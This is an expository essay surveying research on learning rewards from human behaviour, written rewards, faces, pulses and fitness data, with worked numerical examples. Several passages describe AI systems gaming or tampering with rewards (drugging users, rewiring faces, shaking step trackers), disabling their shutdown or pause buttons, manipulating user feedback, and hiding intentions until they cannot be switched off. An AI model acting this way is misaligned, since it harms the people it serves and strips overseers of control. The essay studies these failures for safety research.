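- *Redistribution*, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action but keeps the action's average reward the same: E[R₂(s, a, S′)] = E[R₁(s, a, S′)].
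- *Scaling*: R₂ = cR₁, where c is a positive number.

| Unlimited data | Changes to the reward that the data cannot reveal |
|---|---|
| Every best action in every state | Any change that leaves the same actions best |
| The choices of a person who errs at random, more often when the stakes are small | Shaping and redistribution |
| Comparisons of clips of any length, with random errors of the same kind | Changes to rewards for impossible events |
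| Comparisons of clips without errors | Scaling, changes to rewards for impossible events and, in some environments, more |
| Choices between gambles over whole histories | Scaling, shaping that gives all starting states the same potential, and changes to rewards for events that never arise |

For the first row, the exact condition is that some function Ψ satisfies E[R₂(s, a, S′) + γΨ(S′)] ≤ Ψ(s), with equality only for the actions that were best under R₁. In this row, the person must sometimes take each of the best actions. The zero reward makes all actions equally good, so it no longer fits someone who never takes some of them.

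Random errors make the data more informative. If someone always takes the lift, we learn only that she prefers it to the stairs. If she sometimes takes the stairs and her errors follow the Bradley-Terry formula, we can also calculate the difference in reward from how often she does so. Comparisons between clips in the backflip experiment could not determine which reward should count as zero, but Skalse and colleagues also allow comparisons with an empty clip, which do determine it.

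Even if a person makes no mistakes when comparing outcomes, the comparisons may not be enough to determine even the best policy. Suppose a person ranks three outcomes A, B and C in that order. Rewards of 10, 9 and 0 fit this ranking, but so do rewards of 10, 1 and 0. An agent choosing between B for certain and a coin toss between A and C should take B in the first case and the coin toss in the second. Most of the other sources determine the best policy, as long as the agent works in the environment where it learned the reward.

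In a new environment, that guarantee can fail completely. Suppose an action has two equally likely outcomes, each worth 1. Rewards of 5 and −3 have the same average, so they fit the person's choices equally well. If the second outcome becomes 90% likely, the action is still worth 1 under the true reward but 0.5 − 2.7 = −2.2 under the alternative. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for actions whose outcome probabilities differ between the old and new environments, any chosen set of average values can be produced by some reward that fits the old data. The proof applies to rewards that can depend on the next state.

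All these results assume that people choose in the way the learning algorithm expects. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real people rarely do.

### A lost chess game

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what we can infer about someone whose rationality is unknown. They describe a person as a reward R and a *planner* p, which represents all of the person's skill, bias and confusion. The planner turns the reward into a policy π, so p(R) = π. An observer sees only π and has to work out both p and R.

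Suppose a woman loses a game of chess to her young nephew after leaving her queen undefended. She had three possible moves, and a win is worth +1 and a loss −1 to someone who wants to win:

| Move | Chance of winning | Value if she wants to win | Value if she wants her nephew to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the queen | 10% | −0.8 | +0.8 |
| Defend the queen | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Attack | 70% | +0.4 | −0.4 |

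A woman who makes a bad move against her young nephew may be a competent player who wants him to win and chose the move with the highest value for that goal. She may also want to win herself but always pick the move with the lowest value. Both explanations predict the same move in every position. A more ordinary explanation is that she wants to win, plays weakly and missed a threat. An assistant that helps her play better needs to know which is true, because otherwise it may help her beat a child she wanted to encourage.

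For any person, reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged. Suppose planner p and reward R produce the behaviour π, and let −p be the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. Any reward also fits any behaviour, since a planner can produce π whatever the reward is. So whatever an assistant does, under some reward that fits the behaviour its regret is at least half the worst regret possible.

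Watching the woman play in tournaments would not settle whether she let her nephew win. If she wins there, most people would conclude that she did, but the same games also fit a planner that always wants to win and plays well against adults and badly against children. Asking her does not help either, since her answer is more behaviour to explain. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation, so further observation cannot help.

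Scientists usually choose between theories that fit the data by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward. Running the planner on the reward gives the behaviour, so no pair that fits can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself. Three absurd pairs come close to this minimum:

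- a planner that ignores its reward and always produces π, with a reward of zero
- a planner that takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing exactly what the person does
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a penalty of 1 for doing exactly what the person does

A sensible account of the person is probably much longer, because it would have to specify every bias exactly. For example, irrelevant numbers such as the last digits of a social security number affect how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about which choices are rational, and people even change their own minds about it.

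This last step is a conjecture, and the most disputable part of the argument. If the brain calculates actions from something like a reward, the shortest description of behaviour might contain the sensible pair of planner and reward, and simplicity would favour that pair over the three absurd ones. But reversing both the planner and the reward takes very little extra code, so the opposite pair would be almost as short. It is doubtful whether such a small difference should count, because it depends on the programming language.

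Examining a person's internal reasoning might help us infer their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls a bet at poker either because she wants Bob's money or because she wants to flatter him by losing. If we could read her reasoning, we might find that she judges his hand from the cards on the table, which suggests that she wants the money, or from his confident manner, which suggests that she wants to please him. We would still have to know what the symbols in her reasoning refer to, which is hard to establish in a brain.

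People interpret each other's goals every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They call these beliefs *normative assumptions* and argue that they cannot be learned from observation alone. A machine would need some of them too.

### Assuming or learning how people err

Researchers usually assume that people make random errors but choose better actions more often. This rules out the perfectly incompetent chess player, but many human errors are not random. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. If the assistant knows that people underestimate how long tasks take, it can infer that the student wanted to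 finish on time. If it assumes that the student overvalues immediate rewards, it may infer that she enjoys writing all night, and delete the paper so she can write it again.

If we know a person's bias, their behaviour can reveal more about their goals than rational behaviour would. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person near a hole, with a reward in each of two directions. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows the person is optimistic can tell which reward is larger.

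Shah and colleagues tested whether a program could learn the biases from data instead. They simulated people walking around small grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some looked only a few steps ahead, some gave in to nearby temptations and others misjudged risks. Half of them also made random errors. A neural network learned how each kind of person planned, and used what it learned to infer the rewards. The researchers then measured how much of the maximum true reward an agent could earn by planning with the inferred rewards.

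On average, the agent earned 67% when the program assumed the person was perfectly rational and 80% when it assumed the person made random errors. The agent earned about 90% when the program first learned the planner from 7,000 examples with known rewards. Without known rewards, the agent earned 86% if the network started from a model of a perfectly rational person and adjusted it. Without that starting point, the agent earned 2.6% because the program could not tell someone pursuing a reward from someone avoiding its opposite, as Armstrong and Mindermann's argument would lead us to expect.

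The neural network was also an imprecise planner. For a perfectly rational person, an exact planning method earned 98%, while the learned one earned 87%. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the biases, though better planners could change that. They also tested only simulated people, whose true rewards they knew.

An observer learning from known rewards would watch the chess player in tournaments, where she presumably wants to win, and use her skill there to interpret the family game. This assumes she plans the same way in both. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people may have different biases in different tasks.

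Another option is to combine several kinds of evidence. Skalse and colleagues prove that two sources together leave less ambiguity about the reward than either alone if each rules out possibilities that the other can't. However, most of the sources they studied leave similar ambiguities within one environment, so they expect more benefit from data gathered in several environments. We still have to assume how people err before we can use the combined evidence to narrow down the reward.

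### Treating a written reward as evidence

Designers make mistakes too, and they often write rewards with particular situations in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that an agent should treat a written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment they were thinking of:

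P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w* · φ̃)

Here w* is the list of weights the designer wants and w̃ is the list she wrote. φ̃ records what an agent following w̃ would typically do in the training environment, such as how many steps it would take on grass. Multiplying each weight in w* by the matching count and adding the results gives the true reward for that behaviour. A larger β means the agent assumes the designer is better at choosing weights that lead to a high true reward. The agent uses Bayes' rule to infer the probable values of w* from w̃.

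In one example, Alice writes a reward for a robot that should reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. Her training map has only grass, dirt and targets, but the robot later encounters lava. Because there was no lava in training, any weight on lava would have led to the same behaviour there, so the robot learns nothing about that weight from the reward Alice wrote.

Suppose reaching the target earns 10 and each step subtracts 1. A short route takes four steps, one of them on lava, and a safe route takes eight. If the extra reward for lava could be −10, 0 or +10, the short route earns a total of −4, 6 or 16, while the safe one always earns 2. A robot that takes Alice's reward literally, with 0 for lava, chooses the short route. A robot that averages the three possibilities does too, because the average is also 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore make the robot plan for the worst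 case, so it takes the safe route.

They tested this on randomly generated maps, with no lava in training and 5% lava afterwards. The robot entered lava much less often than one that followed the written reward literally. In another version, two sensors agreed in training, but lava later gave readings like a target's on one and like grass on the other. The robot went to targets that both sensors identified. The boat race had a similar mismatch between scoring points and winning.

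The robot also had to work without a ready-made lava detector. It still avoided lava when Alice's reward used the raw sensor readings. The robot did worse when a program first labelled every square as grass, dirt or target, because the program sometimes labelled lava as a target.

A robot that plans for the worst case avoids everything unfamiliar. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it would avoid even a giant pot of gold, and they suggest that it should ask the designer about such things. Their method also has to assume something about how designers make mistakes, and it treats the mistakes as random. But the experts who wrote rewards for the hungry-thirsty grid made a systematic mistake, and their rewards could fail even in the environment they were written for.

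Later work kept the basic idea. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets designers write a separate reward for each of several environments, then combines these rewards as evidence about one intended reward. This reduces the designers' work and improves the results. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states another assumption, that the designer implicitly knows the true reward. This is plausible when the goal is to avoid lava, but less so when the goal is to be helpful.

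### Rewarding people's power to reach their goals

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) try to avoid inferring people's goals, because preferences change and cannot be determined from behaviour. They reward a robot for increasing people's ability to reach many possible goals. An assistant could show the chess player the threat to her queen without knowing whether she wants to win or lose, because seeing the threat would let her choose either.

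Each goal in their system is a set of possible outcomes. For each person h and goal g, the robot estimates V_h(g), the probability that the person would reach g if they wanted to. It then calculates:

X_h = Σ_g V_h(g)^ζ

U = −(Σ_h X_h^{−ξ})^η

X_h is roughly the number of goals the person can reach, and its base-2 logarithm is the person's power in bits. U is the robot's reward at that moment, and the robot tries to keep it high over time. Heitzig and Potham set ζ to 2, ξ to 1 and η to 1.1 in their experiment.

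With ζ = 2, someone who can reliably reach either of two goals has X = 2, or one bit of power. Someone who can reach any of four goals, each with a 50% chance, has X = 4 × 0.25 = 1, or zero bits. Heitzig and Potham chose an exponent above 1 so that the robot would value reliable options more than uncertain ones.

The exponent ξ determines how the robot trades one person's power against another's. Suppose two people have two reliable options each, so the sum inside U is ½ + ½ = 1. If the robot leaves one of them with a single option and gives the other a million, the sum rises to slightly more than 1, which lowers the reward. No gain for one person can therefore make up for taking away another's last choice. When people have many options, taking one from someone can be worthwhile if it gives two to a person with equally many, or five to a person with twice as many. The exponent η similarly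 discourages the robot from sacrificing people's power now for more later, or the reverse.

People make mistakes when choosing, so more options are not always better. The best number of options is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably a person picks the action they intend. With β = 2 and ζ = 2, the best number is about six, which gives an X of 2.13, compared with 1.55 for two options and 1.57 for twenty. The robot would also ask for confirmation before acting on an order, since the person may have given it by mistake.

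These calculations still need a model of human error. The robot has to estimate how rational people are, what habits and social norms they follow, and what they expect of each other. It still has to judge how well the chess player can play, even though it avoids guessing what she wants. If it overestimates her skill, it will also overestimate her power.

The designer also has to decide which goals to count. If the designer divides "win the game" into "win quickly" and "win slowly", a player who can do both reliably gets credit for two goals instead of one. The formula gives every goal the same weight, however much the person cares about it. Heitzig and Potham accept this because a broad, general list of goals requires no data about what particular people want.

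They also predict some troubling behaviour. The robot might give people false beliefs about each other if that helped them coordinate. It would usually disable a button that destroys it, because pressing it would permanently deprive people of the robot's help, and it might even disable its pause button if it considered itself very useful. It could also become more powerful than the people it serves, for example by making discoveries that only it can use.

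Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a small grid world with one robot and one simulated person. A locked door stood between the person and their goal, a green square, but the robot did not know what the goal was. In all five training runs, each from a different random starting point, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. With only one person in the grid, the experiment could not test how the robot shares power between people. Heitzig and Potham call for tests with real people in larger environments, and for independent researchers to look for ways the approach could fail.

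## Happiness and health read from faces, voices and heart rates

People show some of their feelings involuntarily, through smiles and frowns, changes in their voices and faster heartbeats. A designer who wants a machine to make people happy could measure these signs and use them as reward. Nobody would have to compare video clips, and the machine would not need a theory of how people make choices.

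In his 2001 article *Super-Intelligent Machines*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed giving intelligent machines an emotion, unconditional love for all humans, instead of constraining them with laws. Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build this recogniser into more capable machines, which would receive positive reward when people were happy and negative reward when they were unhappy. These machines would also learn to predict people's future happiness, and the predictions would count as reward too. The recogniser supplies the reward, as the reward model does for the backflip, but it learns from signs of happiness instead of comparisons.

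### Tiny smiling faces

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who studies the risks of advanced AI, used Hibbard's article as an example of technical failure in a book chapter he drafted in 2006. He imagined a neural network that had learned to distinguish smiling human faces from frowning ones, and asked whether it would also classify a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smiling face. If it did, a powerful enough machine rewarded by that network could get more reward by filling the galaxy with molecule-sized smileys than by making people happy.

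Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, answered that the story contradicts itself, because the machine is intelligent enough to control the galaxy but cannot tell a smiley from a human face, a distinction even simple neural networks can learn. In a later message, he added that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human.

Yudkowsky doubted that examples alone could teach a machine the right concept. In *Magical Categories*, he retells a story, which he says may not be true, about researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. The network correctly classified every photo they had held back for testing, but did no better than chance on the army's own photos. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones.

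Labelled photos leave open a vast number of ways to sort images into smiles and everything else. A black-and-white image with 256 pixels on each side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort them. Each labelled photo rules out half of the remaining ways, so a million photos still leave 2^(2^65,536 − 1,000,000). A learning algorithm has to favour some of these over others, and its choice may not match what the designer had in mind. For example, photos of smiles, frowns, cats and boats do not determine how to classify a molecular smiley.

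As Hibbard said, a network can learn to reject smileys if its training includes them, but somebody has to think of including them. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, an email to Hibbard and several mailing lists, points out that a weak machine cannot make molecular smileys, so people have no chance to mark them as wrong while they can still correct the machine. By the time it can make them, people's frowns have little effect on its reward compared with a vast number of tiny smiles. The same would be true of anything else the recogniser wrongly accepted.

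Rewarding a machine for making people smile would be a problem even if it recognised smiles perfectly, because a smile is only a proxy for happiness. A weak machine can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it would seem to work well. Yudkowsky predicts that a powerful one would wire people's faces into permanent smiles and then start copying them.

Hibbard had already revised the proposal in 2004. In the new version, the machine would keep learning what human happiness looks like, and those it currently recognised as human would confirm or reject its judgements. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference, because the machine could earn reward by mass-producing things that it classified as people and that all agreed that hydrogen atoms are happiness.

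### Whether an intelligent machine would notice the mistake

A superintelligent machine may know exactly what its designers meant, but that knowledge doesn't change its reward function, which still determines which actions are rewarded. As Yudkowsky writes in the email, "The AI *is* the code." Nobody gives the machine its reward function to check and reject if it looks wrong. In the same way, a player could know that the aim of CoastRunners is to win the race and still score more points in the lagoon.

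Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, defends Hibbard's side. He also criticises a scenario by Luke Muehlhauser, in which a machine told to maximise happiness rewires people's brains so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore argues that a machine could do this only if it believed its conclusions could never be wrong, which he calls the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He thinks a truly intelligent machine would know that its concepts are vague and that its design may contain errors, so if its programmers protested about the jars, it should conclude that its reasoning had gone wrong. He predicts that a machine built on the doctrine would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to be safe.

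His argument works if the machine is wrong about a fact, such as whether people in jars are happy. But Yudkowsky's machine need not be wrong about anything, and it correctly predicts which actions will get the highest score from the recogniser. The programmers' protests show that they wanted something else, but the machine may already have this information, and it doesn't change the score. Doubt would help only if the machine were unsure which goal to pursue, and a designer would have to build in that kind of doubt.

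Loosemore also suggests adding "checking code", which would compare the machine's goals with what the programmers said they intended. Yudkowsky had considered this idea in 2011 and warned that a machine told to maximise the programmers' satisfaction with its code might do so most effectively by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asks why a machine that must check with its programmers before acting would rewire their brains before checking.

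The answer depends on the check's design. If approval adds to the machine's score, it becomes one more quantity for the machine to raise by any available means. If the machine cannot act without approval, it would need approval for the rewiring too. This requirement looks safer, but it limits the machine's actions instead of changing its reward, and somebody still has to define what counts as an action and as genuine approval.

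Loosemore expects trouble mainly from machines that reason by strict logic from explicit goals. He prefers designs that satisfy many weak constraints at once, as he thinks human brains do. He notes that about seven billion such brains exist, while there is no working example of the logical design. Neural networks are closer to the design he prefers, but some networks in Zhong and colleagues' coding experiments still edited the tests.

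### The error Hibbard acknowledged

By 2008 Hibbard had changed the target from happiness to "long-term life satisfaction", which the machine would learn to recognise in people. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) acknowledged that every version of his idea was mistaken because the machine would maximise its reward by modifying people to make them easier to satisfy. He still rejected the claim about tiny smiling faces but said his admission had made that argument moot.

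Filling the galaxy with smileys is reward hacking, because it exploits a fault in the recogniser. A better recogniser protects against that, but not against reward tampering, in which the machine modifies the people themselves. If a machine gave people a drug that made them content with anything, a perfect recogniser would correctly detect that they were satisfied.

Some people might accept that outcome, since everyone would be content. Most would probably object that they want to be satisfied with lives they have chosen, and that nobody asked them before changing what satisfies them. So the goal would be ambiguous even with a perfect measure of satisfaction, because people disagree about whether satisfaction produced this way counts.

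### Maximising a signal or learning what is valuable

Hibbard describes his error as one case of a general problem with reinforcement learning, which Marcus Hutter discussed in a 2005 book and Daniel Dewey in *Learning What to Value* (2011). Dewey contrasts two kinds of agent. In slightly simplified notation, the first chooses its next action a by this rule:

a* = arg max_a Σ_h P(h | a) [r₁ + r₂ + … + r_m]

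Here h is one possible history of everything the agent does and observes, P(h | a) is the probability of that history if the agent takes action a, and r₁ to r_m are the rewards in it. The formula includes the rewards but not the reasons for them, so if the agent can seize control of the signal, a history in which it does so gets full credit for its rewards, just like a history in which it helps people.

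Dewey's alternative is an agent that is uncertain about what is valuable:

a* = arg max_a Σ_h P(h | a) Σ_U P(U | h) U(h)

A *utility function* U scores a whole history. The agent considers many such functions and weights each by P(U | h), the probability that U is the right one given the history h. The agent can then treat a smile as evidence about what people value, rather than as the thing to maximise.

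Suppose a household robot can either help its owner with a problem or secretly drug her, and it is considering only two utility functions:

| Action | Reward from smiles | Score if her life going well is what matters | Score if only smiles matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help her | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Drug her | 100 | −50 | 100 |

A robot that maximises reward drugs her, because the reward is 100 for drugging her and 6 for helping her. If Dewey's agent assigns a 90% probability to the view that her life matters, the expected value is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6 for helping and 0.9 × (−50) + 0.1 × 100 = −35 for drugging, so the agent helps her. At 60%, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 = 8.4 for helping and 0.6 × (−50) + 0.4 × 100 = 10 for drugging, so the agent drugs her, even though it still assigns that view the higher probability.

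The agent's safety therefore depends on its probabilities, which come from a rule that somebody has to supply. If the rule counts every smile as evidence that things are going well, the agent can create that evidence by drugging its owner. A good rule would discount a smile that the agent caused with a drug, but this requires an account of how people's values lead to their reactions. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that no amount of observation can provide such an account without further assumptions. The designer also has to put the utility functions on a common scale. If we multiplied the scores in the last column by ten, the agent would drug its owner even at 90%.

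Hadfield-Menell and colleagues later used a similar idea when they made the lava-avoiding robot treat its written reward as evidence.

### What faces reveal

Nobody has tested these arguments on a machine that could rewire its users. Researchers have used ordinary learning programs to study the more basic question of whether people's faces contain enough information to learn from.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, review several reasons to doubt that programs can reliably read feelings from faces. A smile can mean satisfaction, encouragement or amusement, but people also smile when frustrated. Some psychologists think facial expressions are partly tools for influencing others, so their meaning varies with the person and the situation. Many spontaneous expressions last less than half a second, and programs trained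 on posed or exaggerated faces can miss them. People also react late, or before an event they expect, which makes it hard to tell which event a frown is about.

Cui and colleagues then tested whether an agent could learn from people who were not trying to teach it. Seventeen participants watched a simulated bus drive around a grid. The bus earned 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. The participants' pay depended on these points, so they had a reason to care. The researchers said only that they were recording reactions for research.

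Six of the researchers first tried to interpret the faces themselves. They watched each participant's reactions beside a version of the game that disguised which objects were passengers, roadblocks or cars, and ranked the three kinds of object by reward. On average, they put about 60% of the pairs in the right order, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Their individual scores ranged from 41% to 78%, and only the highest was clearly distinguishable from chance.

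A neural network then learned to predict which reward the bus had received from movements of the participants' heads and facial muscles. On new recordings of the same people, it ranked the objects significantly better than chance. In a live test, ten new people each watched a bus that used their reactions to update its estimates of the rewards. The bus earned more reward than one that acted at random for nine of the ten people, and for seven, the rewards it finally rated most likely led to the best behaviour.

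The network's input did not include the game, so Cui and colleagues could also use it for a different task, in which 14 of the participants watched a robot sort cans for recycling. When the researchers averaged the network's scores across participants, the resulting ranking of eight attempts had a correlation of 0.70 with the true ranking, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

These results show that faces carry some information about success, but the network did not learn to recognise happiness, because the researchers labelled each reaction with the points the bus had just won or lost. Training a happiness recogniser in the same way would require recordings labelled with how happy people really were, which nobody can observe. The participants also had nothing to do except watch the bus. At home, a person might frown at a letter from the bank while a robot vacuums the floor, and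 the robot would have to work out that the frown was unrelated to its vacuuming.

In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) studied deliberate teaching by having 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam, aged 6 to 72, press keys to approve or disapprove of an agent that was learning to play a version of Super Mario. The agent used TAMER, a method that learns to predict a person's feedback and uses the prediction in place of a score. People who train TAMER agents tend to give plenty of feedback early on and very little later, so Li and colleagues wanted to know whether facial expressions could replace some of the keypresses.

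The researchers told some museum visitors that the agent would learn from their faces as well as their keypresses, but only the keypresses trained it, because reading faces accurately and instantly in a museum was too difficult. The researchers later trained a network to predict the keypresses from the recorded faces. It was more accurate for visitors who had heard that their faces mattered, since they tended to exaggerate their expressions, and competition between trainers improved its accuracy further. In a simulation, an agent could learn from the predicted feedback alone.

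But an exaggerated smile is a deliberate message, much like a keypress. If programs read faces best when people perform for them, facial feedback is no longer effortless, which was part of its appeal. Performance also makes deception easier. Cui and colleagues warn that someone who knows a robot adapts to reactions could fake them to manipulate it.

An agent's behaviour can also influence how people train it. Li and colleagues describe an earlier TAMER experiment in which researchers made the agent behave worse whenever its trainer gave less feedback. The trainers responded with more feedback, but the agent performed less well. The researchers had programmed this behaviour, but an agent rewarded for getting people to react might learn to do its job badly.

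Some robots have already used children's apparent feelings as reward. Li and colleagues describe a tutoring robot that Gordon and colleagues tested with 34 preschool children over two months. Software estimated from each child's face how positive and how engaged the child felt, and combined the two estimates with fixed weights. The robot learned to motivate different children in different ways. Leite and colleagues built a chess companion that received reward when a child's estimated mood improved after the robot had responded supportively. Both robots follow Hibbard's plan on a small scale. They also share the weakness of his proxy, because a tutor rewarded when a child looks pleased gets no extra reward for teaching the child.

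### A driver's pulse as a warning

*Visceral Machines* (McDuff and Kapoor, 2018) used a bodily reaction that is harder to produce on purpose. When people are startled or anxious, their bodies divert blood from the hands and feet to the muscles and vital organs, which weakens the pulse in a finger. In one recording, a driver's pulse began to weaken before the simulated car hit a wall. A penalty for crashing, by contrast, comes only after the crash, so a learner has to work out which earlier action caused the crash.

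Two men and two women, all experienced drivers, each drove a simulated car through a maze for about 20 minutes with a sensor on one finger. McDuff and Kapoor trained a neural network to predict the strength of the pulse, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the view ahead of the car. They then trained a self-driving car in the same simulator with this reward:

r̂ = λr + (1 − λ)r̃

Here r is the reward for the task, such as the car's speed, r̃ is the predicted pulse strength, and λ sets the balance between them. With λ = 0.5, a car with r = 0.6 gets a total reward of 0.7 in an open passage where r̃ = 0.8. At the same speed beside a wall, where r̃ = 0.2, it gets 0.4.

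McDuff and Kapoor tried three tasks: driving fast, travelling far from the start and reaching a goal. A collision deducted 10 points and ended the attempt. In every task, the car learned faster from some mixture of the two rewards than from either reward alone, and they report fewer collisions during learning.

Four people driving in one maze are too few to support conclusions about drivers in general. The main driving results also used only one participant's network, and that participant's pulse was the hardest of the four to predict. Perhaps even a rough imitation of human nervousness is useful, or perhaps any frequent signal that drops near walls would have helped, whether or not it came from a human body.

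No person was connected to a sensor while the car learned. An already trained network computed the reward from camera images, so the car could not tamper with the reward by calming or frightening a driver. It could still hack the reward by finding views that the network misjudged. McDuff and Kapoor call the reward intrinsic because it imitates feedback from a nervous system, although the nervous systems were the four drivers', not the car's. The signal is much narrower than happiness, since a calm driver may be content or bored.

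### "Improve my fitness"

*Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a 2025 preprint of a book chapter by the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton, proposes using such measurements far more widely. Silver led the work on AlphaGo at DeepMind, and Sutton helped develop the standard formulation that places reward outside the agent. They argue that AI systems depend too heavily on people who judge an action before seeing its results. For example, an expert who rates a health assistant's advice cannot reward a good strategy without recognizing that it is good.

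"Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes *grounded rewards*, signals that measure the actual effects of an action. A health assistant could learn from its user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor from exam results. People can also provide grounded rewards, for example by eating a cake and reporting that it was tasty. An expert's judgment based only on reading the recipe would not be grounded.

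A single measurement would make a poor goal for a general assistant. A reward for lowering the user's resting heart rate, for instance, would be highest if the heart stopped. Silver and Sutton therefore suggest that a neural network should choose and combine measurements to suit the user's request. If the user types "improve my fitness", the network might calculate the reward from heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The user then reports how satisfied they are, and the system uses these reports to adjust the network.

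This creates two levels of learning. At the lower level, the agent tries to maximise the current combination of measurements. At the upper level, the system looks for the combination that leads to the best feedback from the user. With three measurements, we could write the lower-level reward as:

r_w = w₁ × steps + w₂ × sleep − w₃ × heart rate

The upper level chooses the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃. This resembles Singh and colleagues' search for the hungry-thirsty animal's reward, with the user's satisfaction in place of fitness. Unlike that animal, which could not change the fitness measure, an agent may be able to change what satisfies its user.

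Suppose all the weights start at 1. We count steps in thousands per day, sleep in hours, and heart rate in beats per minute above 60. The table compares three plans with invented numbers:

| Plan | Steps | Sleep | Heart rate | Reward at first | Reward after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate exercise | 8 | 8 | 5 | 11 | 13 |
| Hard exercise | 16 | 6 | 4 | 18 | 12 |
| Tracker on a machine that shakes it | 100 | 8 | 5 | 103 | 36 |

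If the agent considers only the two exercise plans, it first pushes the user to exercise hard. The user complains of exhaustion, so the upper level reduces the weight on steps to 0.25 and raises the weight on sleep to 2. Moderate exercise now gets a higher reward, so a few words from the user change what the agent learns from then on. Silver and Sutton hope that a small amount of human data can guide a large amount of independent learning in this way.

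### Byrnes's criticism

The last row of the table comes from an example by Steven Byrnes in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He points out that an agent could attach the user's step tracker to a paint shaker, drug the user to increase their hours of sleep, or force the user to do endless cardio training under threat of death. In the table, the shaken tracker scores highest both before and after the feedback.

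A user whose tracker had disappeared would certainly complain, and the upper level could then reduce the weight on steps to zero. Byrnes replies that every available combination of measurements rewards something dangerous if a capable enough agent maximises it, so a sophisticated method for choosing among them does not help. He imagines 100 measurements and calls the set of possible combinations a "100-dimensional snake pit".

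The user's feedback may not stay reliable either. Byrnes thinks an agent pursuing the current combination would have a reason to stop the user from changing it, because a change would interfere with its present goal. Silver and Sutton mention in a footnote that the feedback itself could instead be the agent's overall objective. Byrnes answers that the agent could then get more reward by forcing the user to give good feedback, or by modifying the user to want to give it. This is the error Hibbard acknowledged in 2012. Less powerful agents could manipulate users in milder ways. For example, a fitness assistant might get better reports by persuading its user to expect less, without improving the user's fitness.

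Silver and Sutton argue that feedback lets people correct a reward as its faults appear. They discuss a paperclip-making machine that might use up the Earth's resources. If the system took account of people's concern, it could change the reward long before that happened. People do the same for each other when they set a target, notice that someone is gaming it, and change the target. An agent that kept learning could also notice that its behaviour was causing distress and adapt. Silver and Sutton expect the slow pace of real-world trials, such as those for new drugs, to act as a natural brake. But they also write that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment" and that agents acting on their own for long periods leave people fewer opportunities to intervene.

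Byrnes agrees that correction works at present. Developers train an agent, see what it does, switch it off if they dislike the result, and change the reward. OpenAI could have dealt with the circling boat this way. But Byrnes expects the method to fail once an agent can plan well enough to foresee the correction. Such an agent might behave well and hide its intentions until nobody could switch it off. Silver and Sutton's defence depends on keeping the feedback outside such an agent's influence, but they do not explain what would do that.

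Byrnes's prediction in turn depends on which goals agents learn. He accepts that an agent may not pursue exactly what its reward function measures. Many people refuse to try an addictive drug because they do not want to become addicts, even though the drug would strongly activate the brain's reward system. An agent might likewise learn to care about its user's health and refuse to tamper with the tracker. But its learned goals could also differ from the reward in harmful ways, and an agent that protects its present goals is hard to correct. Byrnes sees no reason to expect errors in what the agent learns to cancel out errors in the reward.

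Rewarding the agent only for the user's fitness over the next hour would make elaborate schemes less worthwhile. It would also remove much of the agent's ability to plan for months or years, which is one of the main attractions of Silver and Sutton's proposal. Byrnes believes a safe reward function probably exists, but says nobody has found one yet.

One reader objected in the comments that reward hacking might stop AI systems from becoming powerful. If agents keep producing research papers that look good but are wrong, companies will have to solve the problem before they can build anything dangerous. Byrnes replied that companies could get useful work from an agent without solving it. They could have a person press a reward button only after confirming that the work had succeeded. An agent told to earn a billion dollars would get no reward until the money was in the bank and someone had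 checked how it got there. He argued that this would work until the agent could seize the button.

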